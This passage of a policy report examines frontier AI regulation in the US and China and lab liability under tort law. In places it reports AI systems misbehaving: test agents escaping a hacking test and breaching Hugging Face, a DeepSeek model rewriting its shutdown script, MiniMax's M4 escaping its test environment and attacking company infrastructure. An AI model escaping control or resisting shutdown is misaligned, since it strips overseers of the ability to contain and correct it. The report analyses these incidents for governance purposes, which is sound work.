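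But the lab still writes the plan, and ARI objects that the plan doesn't have to be adequate. A lab that promised to test for biological weapons abilities once a year, and did so, would comply fully even if it released a new model every two months. The lab can also rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

The deadlines are less demanding than they look because not every serious incident triggers them. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have ended on 27 August and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August, both well before it told Australia. But SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives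 its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents might have met that test, though this is open to dispute. Even a prompt report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the people in Canberra who had to repair the portal.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a lab that only just qualifies, with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. If delaying a launch would cost more than the fine, the fine alone is not enough reason to wait, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might be.

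State laws could also be struck down or overridden. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and most of the debate in Washington about a federal AI law has been over whether Congress should override the states' laws.

### What Congress is considering

In June, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft AI bill that would suspend state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group objecting that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) suggested that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a chance of becoming the first comprehensive federal framework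 for frontier AI. A separate bill to create an AI Safety Board failed to advance on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord.

The most powerful backers are in the Senate, where the majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms under discussion. Labs would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the lab could challenge the decision in federal court. The law would override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require labs to work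 with government experts.

ARI has published a more detailed plan of its own. The table compares both with what the government does now.

| | Federal practice in 2026 | Senate talks, September | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA sets the hacking threshold, CAISSI tests by agreement | In dispute | Government first, approved private firms later |
| What a lab must meet | Unpublished criteria | A duty to design against catastrophic risk | Minimum standards set by a regulator |
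| Power to stop a model | Requests, and export controls of doubtful legality | Government can block a release | Emergency order of 72 hours, longer with a court's approval |
| State laws | Still apply | Overridden | States can set stricter rules |

Unlike a list of required tests, a duty of care still applies when a model does something legislators didn't foresee. But it is vague, so a lab and a regulator can disagree in good faith about how much care is enough, and a court would have to settle the dispute with little precedent. Minimum standards are clearer, but they go out of date, and writing them requires expertise.

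ARI would have the regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle and never lower the required margin of safety. Inspectors would check whether a lab follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually help with the first check, but the government would always decide whether the framework is good enough. This would stop a lab from passing an audit by meeting a low standard it set for itself, which the Accord allows. However, the proposal relies on being able to measure safety margins, and Cotra's doubts about auditing apply here too.

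The emergency power is the best part of the plan. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this had been the law in June, the order against Anthropic would have expired on Monday 15 June unless officials had gone to court. They would have had to produce their evidence there, and Anthropic could have called someone like Stamos to dispute it.

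A federal bill could leave people worse off through its effect on state laws. If Congress replaces SB 53 with a strong federal law, labs gain a single set of rules and the public loses little, but if the federal law is weak, labs will have fewer duties than they have today. ARI's approach, which lets states go further than the federal minimum, avoids that risk but allows the rules to differ between states.

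### What the labs ask for

Besides the plans their leaders published in July, the labs have taken positions on particular federal powers. Days after the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic endorsed the power the government had just used against it, provided that a statute granted the power and the government exercised it through a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the statement. OpenAI opposes permanent government control over access and has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support.

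One plausible reason companies would ask for regulation is predictability. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) observed that without clear rules, labs have to deal with "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and an investor would reasonably worry about a company whose main product can become unavailable for 18 days. The labs may also expect a federal law to replace stricter state laws and to burden smaller rivals more than it burdens them.

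These motives don't make the proposals bad, though they are a reason not to let the labs draft the law. Under ARI's plan, developers would have real input into the standards, but the regulator would make the final decision.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most rules so far apply to a model when it is released. Entity-based regulation would instead supervise the company that builds the models. Suppose a lab sells one frontier model, uses a second to write its code and is still training a third. A pre-release review examines only the first, while a supervisor of the company could examine all three, as well as the lab's monitoring, security and chain of command.

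The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for this. An inspector who knew the company might have asked who was on call when the alarm went off in June, what they knew and whether they had the authority to stop the test. No examination of the model would have revealed those facts.

ARI's plan would cover models that a lab uses only internally, and it would set up a permanent team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's team for the largest banks. Each lab would name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Every quarter, the lab would tell the government in confidence how far AI had taken over its research, and it would report any major change within four business days. The regulator would badly need this information, because automation may speed up progress so much that standards written for one year's models are useless by the next.

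One drawback is that ARI's definition would miss some companies. It covers only companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that trained such a model for $70 million and spent nothing else on training would not be covered, and avoiding coverage becomes easier as computing gets cheaper. Raising or lowering the thresholds helps only for a while. Another drawback is that examiners who spend years inside a lab may come to see things as its staff do. Critics already make this complaint about METR and Anthropic.

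Regulating models and regulating companies work better together, because it takes a rule about models to catch a dangerous one from an obscure company and a rule about companies to prevent careless handling of an unreleased model. But rules about companies also give officials a detailed view of a private firm's affairs and more ways to hurt it, and whether that is acceptable depends on the officials.

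### Customer, promoter and possible owner

The US government is an awkward regulator of the labs because it also promotes their industry and wants several other things from them. Trump created the SI Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). A regulator with that mission will find it hard to delay a model for three months if a Chinese lab might catch up in the meantime.

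The government is also a customer of the labs. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that the companies that offered safety ideas in August were also trying to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The government can use its buying power to improve safety by putting security requirements into contracts without waiting for Congress. In June it was considering privacy and security terms for companies whose models process its data. But a department that relies on a model for its daily work will be slow to demand that the model be withdrawn.

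The government might also become a part owner of the labs. Trump has floated having it take stakes in leading AI companies and give pieces of them to the public. That would let citizens share in the profits, which has some appeal if AI displaces their jobs. But each time officials blocked a release, they would lower the value of voters' stakes.

Governments often have mixed interests, but a state with no stake in AI might know too little to regulate it. In other industries, governments have dealt with this by giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the 1970s and gave safety regulation to a new agency. With AI, the administration has moved in the opposite direction by bringing the testing centre closer to the White House.

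### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The worst conflict has been over the government's military use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

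The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

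The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority accepted this. A commander who relies on a model to plan an operation needs to know that the supplier will not change the model's behaviour halfway through because someone at the company objects. There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a government that uses surveillance badly, but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and it is not obvious that he should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

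Still, the control the government objected to is a main reason for making labs responsible. If a lab risks losing government business by insisting on limits, some other labs will ask for fewer. People under surveillance or in the path of an autonomous weapon are the most likely to suffer as a result, and the government cannot judge their complaints neutrally when it is the one using the AI.

The dispute also casts some doubt on the June letter, which was sent to a company the administration was already fighting in court. Anthropic got a binding order, while OpenAI got a request two weeks later. The reason for the difference may have been innocent, since officials had received a specific warning about Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's launch was restricted too. The Commerce Department also lifted its order within weeks, after Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its work on the government's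 concerns had "yielded significant progress". Nobody outside the government can tell from the public evidence whether the dispute influenced the decision. A published standard and a hearing before a judge would have made it much easier to find out.

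## What does China require of its labs, and what happens once a model's weights are public?

A Chinese lab has to register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public, while US labs face no such requirement at home. The registration checks mostly concern what the chatbot says, and they apply to the online service rather than the model's weights. This leaves a large gap, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba publish weights that anyone can download. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

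### How a chatbot gets approved

China has no single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide. The main rules for labs are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, as the lead authority. For a new chatbot, the process works roughly like this:

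1. The lab tests the model against a national technical standard. Under the 2024 version, it draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. The lab checks what the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of legitimate ones, some of them about Chinese politics and history.
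3. The lab sends its security assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests before the national office decides.
4. The CAC gives the service a registration number and adds it to a public list. The lab registers its algorithm separately.
5. After launch, the lab must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from.

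The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None is about a model helping someone make a virus or escaping human control. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so this process would not have covered similar agents in a Chinese lab.

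Even so, China, unlike the United States, has a regulator with clear legal power to examine chatbots before launch and long practice in doing so. Adding questions about weapons to its tests would be much easier than creating such a regulator.

### Rules about catastrophic risk

China addresses catastrophic risk mainly in guidance that labs are free to ignore. The broadest example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee. Its second version contains over 30 measures for the different stages of a model's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For instance, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and operators should keep logs. A third version followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing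 safety organisation, reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause on AI. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #23*, took the clause as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. It commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but doesn't require labs to do any testing.

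Ethics review comes closer to a binding duty on research. Draft measures described in Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* would apply to AI research in China that might endanger health, dignity or public order, whether or not it leads to a public service. CMS's list of sensitive activities includes developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety risks. Ethics rules from 2023 require such work to undergo a second review by outside experts. A frontier agent might well qualify, though the category seems to have been written for machines such as self-driving cars.

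A comprehensive AI law in China is still only an academic proposal. By 2026 three groups of scholars had each drafted a version, the latest based at Nanjing University, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same update describes a 90-page report on AI agents, in which a standards body mapped 11 threats and proposed eight new standards.

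Courts have moved a little faster. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes the provider of generative AI software liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the developer's duty of care increases relative to the users' as a system becomes more autonomous. A lab that sells agents should therefore have to be more careful than one that sells a chatbot.

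### What the companies have promised

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Seventeen signed AI Safety Commitments at the end of 2024, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025) reports that 18 later disclosed how they had carried them out. DeepSeek has made the most detailed promise so far. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

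DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, so it can approve a model for online use but not for publication, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). When deciding on publication, it assigns the model a tier in each area of risk.

| Tier | Ability in that area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
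|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same, and a documented margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

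Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters used on its own service, because those filters stay on its servers and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, calls this a response to the weaker control that comes with open weights. This testing is probably the best part of the policy. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active.

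A weakness of the tiers is that they shift as stronger open-weight models come out. Suppose that in March DeepSeek has a model slightly better at hacking than any open-weight model. It belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. In April a competitor publishes a stronger one, and DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed. This is partly reasonable, since publishing an ability that anyone can already download adds little risk. But if every lab used the same rule, each release would make the next easier to justify, and no lab would have to ask whether the ability should be public.

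The committee has at least seven members, the minimum under the 2023 ethics rules. They come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts join when necessary. Phoenix's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the company can pause a release, substitute another version or remove a dangerous ability. But DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, so outsiders can't check it. Liu doubts whether labs will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to the Accord's signatories, but they at least have to hire an external auditor.

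MiniMax, another Chinese lab, went further with its M4 model. During testing, M4 broke published cryptographic schemes, escaped its test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax left some abilities out of the general release and planned to offer them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper that presents such restraint as proof of Chinese responsibility. The admission that the model attacked MiniMax's infrastructure is more credible than the praise because it is embarrassing.

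### What outsiders can see of enforcement

The CAC clearly enforces its rules about content and registration. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Outsiders know much less about how it treats dangerous capabilities. They cannot see the results of security assessments, and they don't know how many models have failed or whether officials have ever delayed a model because of what it could do.

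They therefore have to guess from what gets released. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can certainly stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, so officials must not have seen DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The inference seems right, but it doesn't show whether officials reached that view by studying the test results closely or without looking at them.

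Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds. He thinks fear of dissidents is less likely to do so, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to organise, and some political restrictions are trained into the models' weights.

American secrecy is also a problem, as the hidden testing framework shows. But leaks, lawsuits and senators' letters revealed a good deal about what US labs did in 2026, while few people in China can force a lab or a ministry to disclose anything. So the lack of reports of Chinese agents breaking into other companies' systems is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

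### How a lab loses control of a model

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how a developer can lose control of its model. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Scientific American reported that Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 27 July so that others could host and modify the model. In August the US legal technology company Harvey unveiled Tenet, a model for legal work that it had built on K3, according to *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

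| Stage | Who can recall the model? | Who can monitor its use? | Who can correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 runs only on Moonshot's servers | Moonshot, or Beijing by ordering Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot, for every user at once |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | Nobody, once strangers have copies | Moonshot on its own service only | Moonshot can publish a fix, but nobody has to install it |
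| A US company runs a copy | That company, or a US authority with power over it | That company | That company |
| The company alters its copy and shares it | Nobody can reach every copy | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy, and Moonshot's fixes may no longer work |

Once Moonshot publishes K3's weights, it can no longer recall the model anywhere, including in China. The Chinese government can still order Chinese companies to stop running copies, but it has little power over a copy in California. Neither can ensure that the model's safeguards stay in place because, as Hedlin points out, people who have the weights can often remove those safeguards easily.

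Beijing's last chance to protect people abroad therefore comes before a model's weights are published, and it began to act at that stage in October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until the list is final, companies must register before they transfer or license any of these technologies abroad. The proposal would ban the export of technology for AI-driven malicious code and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. It excludes access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US order against Anthropic, by contrast, treated online access as an export.

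China's controls restrict open weights only lightly. In Phoenix's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), a spokesperson said that one aim was to keep AI under human control, but that companies wishing to open-source AI technology would get automatic licences. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, presumably because controlling it would be pointless. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October.

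The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the purpose and the price. Nobody knows the recipient or destination of weights that anybody can download, and the announcement lists no safety tests among the information required. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of weights if it wanted to. Registration does little to protect foreigners until officials are prepared to refuse it.

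### The case for open weights

Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a lab. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* stresses that users keep control of their data, can adapt the model and can work with modest resources. Researchers can examine a model directly instead of asking its maker for access, which would remove one of METR's difficulties with Anthropic. Open weights also help defenders, and Xinhua reports that investigators used a Chinese open-weight model for forensic work on the Hugging Face break-in.

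Openness also limits the power of labs and home governments over everyone else. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argues that open weights keep AI from remaining in the hands of corporate giants. The newspaper is state-owned, and Beijing has its own reasons to like open weights, including influence abroad and pressure on US rivals' prices, but the argument still has force. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June, its foreign customers could do nothing, whereas a firm with its own copy of K3 could have kept using it. The drawback is that firms could also keep using their copies if K3 turned out to be dangerous.

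How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Hedlin. If that gap holds, the abilities that led US officials to restrict Mythos in June 2026 will be in a downloadable model by about January 2027. The restriction would then have given defenders some months to repair their software, which is useful but temporary protection.

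### What can still be done

Duties on a lab are most useful before it publishes a model's weights, while it can still decide not to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a lab publishes weights only if there is credible evidence that it can reduce the risks effectively. Unlike under DeepSeek's approach, a rival's careless release would not count as evidence of safety. It is hard to settle who should judge the evidence. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a government could offer open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification. A lab abroad might accept because a certificate would help it win customers, but a lab that expected to fail would decline.

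Delaying the release of a model's weights also helps. While the model is available only as a service, its maker can watch for misuse and fix the problems it finds, and defenders get the same kind of head start as under the US early-access review. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot planned to release K3's weights only ten days after the model's launch. A bank that takes a month to update its systems would gain little from a ten-day delay.

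Labs can try to build safeguards into the weights themselves, for example through unlearning, which means erasing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* finds such techniques promising but reports that critics think they either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Leaving an ability out, as MiniMax did with M4, is also a weak safeguard if a determined user can train the model to regain it.

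After a model's weights are published, the companies that host it are the best remaining target for regulation. A model the size of M4, with 2.7 trillion parameters, would need 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most people will use a copy hosted by someone else. A government could require large hosts to filter dangerous requests, keep logs and withdraw a model when a serious fault is found. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

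Duties on hosts would not cover smaller models, some of which run on a personal device, or criminals and foreign agencies with their own hardware. They also depend on the government of the host's country. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI. In the other countries, a host that learns of a serious fault in K3 may have no official to report it to and no duty to take the model down.

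## Can courts make labs pay for the harm they cause?

People harmed by a frontier model can sue the lab even if no regulator has written a rule about the danger. In the United States, they would rely mainly on tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Liability holds a lab accountable because the lab has to explain its conduct to a court that can make it pay. The prospect of paying should also give labs a financial reason to prevent accidents.

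Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not cover the whole sum, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. But US copyright law sets minimum payments for each work copied, so authors can claim without proving how much they lost. Someone injured by an AI agent usually has to prove their losses.

### Proving negligence

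To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and caused her damage as a result. In the earlier example, a patient received the wrong drug after an AI agent wiped her hospital's records. This time, the lab, the software firm and the hospital are all in California, so no foreign law is involved.

The lab's duty of care is probably the easiest part of the patient's case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. The patient doesn't need a contract with the lab. Her case would be harder if a criminal had used the model to attack the hospital. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when someone else's misuse was unforeseeable,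 and states already disagree about whether gun makers can be liable for shootings.

Labs will struggle to call many of these harms unforeseeable. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described an imaginary company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the containment. Two years later OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test in a similar way. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

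Breach is harder to prove, because the patient has to show what a careful lab would have done differently, and the lab holds the evidence. Even a state government can have trouble getting it. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A jury also has to follow technical testimony, and many of the leading experts have close ties to the labs. Worse, a lab that investigates a danger creates a record that a claimant could later use against it, so the threat of a negligence suit may discourage labs from investigating. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require such investigations or treat them as evidence of care.

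The patient must then prove causation. The lab will reply that the software firm let the agent delete files and that the hospital kept its backups where the agent could reach them. A court can divide the cost among all who contributed, but the patient must still persuade the court that better testing would have caught the fault. In other cases the victim may not know whom to sue. If a thief uses a model to steal a man's bank password, the man may never learn that AI was involved.

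Her allergic reaction clearly counts as damage. Courts have much more trouble with harm to society at large, such as interference in an election, and with small losses spread over many people. If an agent read someone's records but never misused them, that person may have little to claim for.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The lab can still argue that it took reasonable care, and overcoming that argument is the hardest part of the patient's case.

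### When voluntary standards count

Nobody can sue a lab simply for breaking the Accord, but breaking it can still count against the lab in court. Judges usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry legal force, including the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

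The Accord's signatories are due to set minimum standards by the end of January 2027. Suppose those standards require labs to cut test agents off from the internet, but a lab leaves a connection open and an agent uses it to damage a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could show the jury the standard and ask why the lab didn't follow it.

This might tempt labs to write easy standards, but following common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that its absence put at risk. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

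$$B < P \times L,$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a $1 million monitoring system would prevent a 1% chance of $500 million in damage, the expected loss is $5 million, and a lab that does without the system is negligent even if every other lab does the same.

The formula is harder to apply to frontier AI than to tugboats, because shipowners had long experience of storms, while nobody can reliably estimate how often a new model will try to leave its test environment. A court can still use the formula when the precaution is cheap and the danger obvious. The hacking tests seem to be such a case, since OpenAI could have extended to them a monitoring tool it already used elsewhere.

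A lab can also be sued for deception over its public promises. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. For this claim, the state doesn't have to show that any particular person was injured. The drawback is that lawyers may then advise labs to promise less.

### Liability without fault

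Under strict liability, a lab would pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful. People who sued would no longer have to prove that the lab had been careless, but they would still have to prove that it caused their harm.

US courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Frontier AI fits some of these criteria fairly well, since only a few companies develop it and the possible harm is enormous, but its potential benefits are also enormous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably put it in this category, but add that judges rarely add new activities and usually stop applying strict liability to dangerous objects once the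 maker has sold them.

The argument therefore works better for a lab's internal tests than for its products. Hundreds of hacking agents running without safeguards on a lab's own servers are a bit like explosives in the lab's warehouse. The agent in the hospital is more like explosives the lab has sold, and a model with public weights is completely out of the lab's control.

The case for strict liability is also stronger if reasonable care can't prevent the harm. If OpenAI's agents got out because the company neglected basic cybersecurity, as the United Nations panel thought possible, care would have prevented the break-in and negligence law can deal with it. The panel's more worrying explanation was that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules. If that explanation is right, a lab might take reasonable care and still cause harm, and its victims would get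 nothing under negligence law.

Claimants can also try product liability, a separate set of rules on defective goods that imposes strict liability in some cases in many states. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed at least some of a parent's claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The lawsuit included claims of strict liability and negligence, according to the National Law Review, which also describes a consolidated product liability action against OpenAI in California. These cases could settle how the law classifies AI models, but their facts are very different from harm caused by a rogue agent.

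The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several labs had worked on a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A lab that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered copies. The bill would also void contracts in which labs shift this liability to their customers.

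That last provision would protect the software firm in the hospital case if thousands of patients had suffered. But the bill would not help if only one patient had been harmed, and an accident that killed 99 people might leave their families to prove negligence in the ordinary way. The bill would preserve existing claims, so nobody would be worse off than today.

Critics worry that strict liability would stop labs from doing useful work, because a lab would pay for the harm its model does but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a carefully tested model would bring the lab $5 billion in profit and everyone else $30 billion in benefits, with an expected $8 billion in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain a net $27 billion. Under strict liability the lab would expect to lose $3 billion and would cancel the model, while under negligence the lab would owe nothing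 and would release it.

Defenders can reply that under a negligence rule, victims bear $8 billion in losses so that other people can enjoy the benefits. If the benefits are that large, a government could subsidise the lab and still make it compensate the people it harms. The critics' argument is more persuasive for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, partly because money does little for people who have been killed. The argument is also less of a problem for the model bill, which doesn't cover everyday accidents.

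### When the harm is larger than the lab

A serious weakness of both negligence and strict liability is that a lab cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, so the expected loss is $20 billion. The lab could remove the risk entirely with a precaution that costs $10 billion. But it has only $500 billion in assets, so its expected bill is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which is less than the precaution costs.

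| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $20 billion | $0 |
| Lab's expected bill for harm | $5 billion | $0 |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $10 billion |
| Total cost to the lab | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Total cost to society, including the lab | $20 billion | $10 billion |

A lab that cares only about money would decline the precaution, even though it would save society $10 billion on average. The lab would plainly be negligent under Hand's formula, but that wouldn't change its decision, because no court can collect the missing $1.5 trillion. The precaution would pay for itself only if the lab had at least $1 trillion in assets.

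Real executives also care about their reputations and their own safety, so the example overstates the problem somewhat. But it is too optimistic in other ways. Much of a lab's value would disappear after a disaster its own model caused, leaving less for the victims. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think making the defendant pay in full would be unfair.

The lab also has to estimate the 1% itself. If several labs face the same danger, the ones that most underestimate it will be the most eager to go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize's value. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a lab that is sure nothing will go wrong.

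### Insurance, capital and near misses

Lawmakers could require labs to buy liability insurance. If an insurer covered the full $2 trillion, a fair premium would be $20 billion, and a lab could avoid it by spending $10 billion on the precaution. Labs would pay regular premiums instead of facing only a remote lawsuit, and insurers could inspect them and charge more for poor safety. This works only if insurers can tell good practice from bad, which is hard without past catastrophes to learn from.

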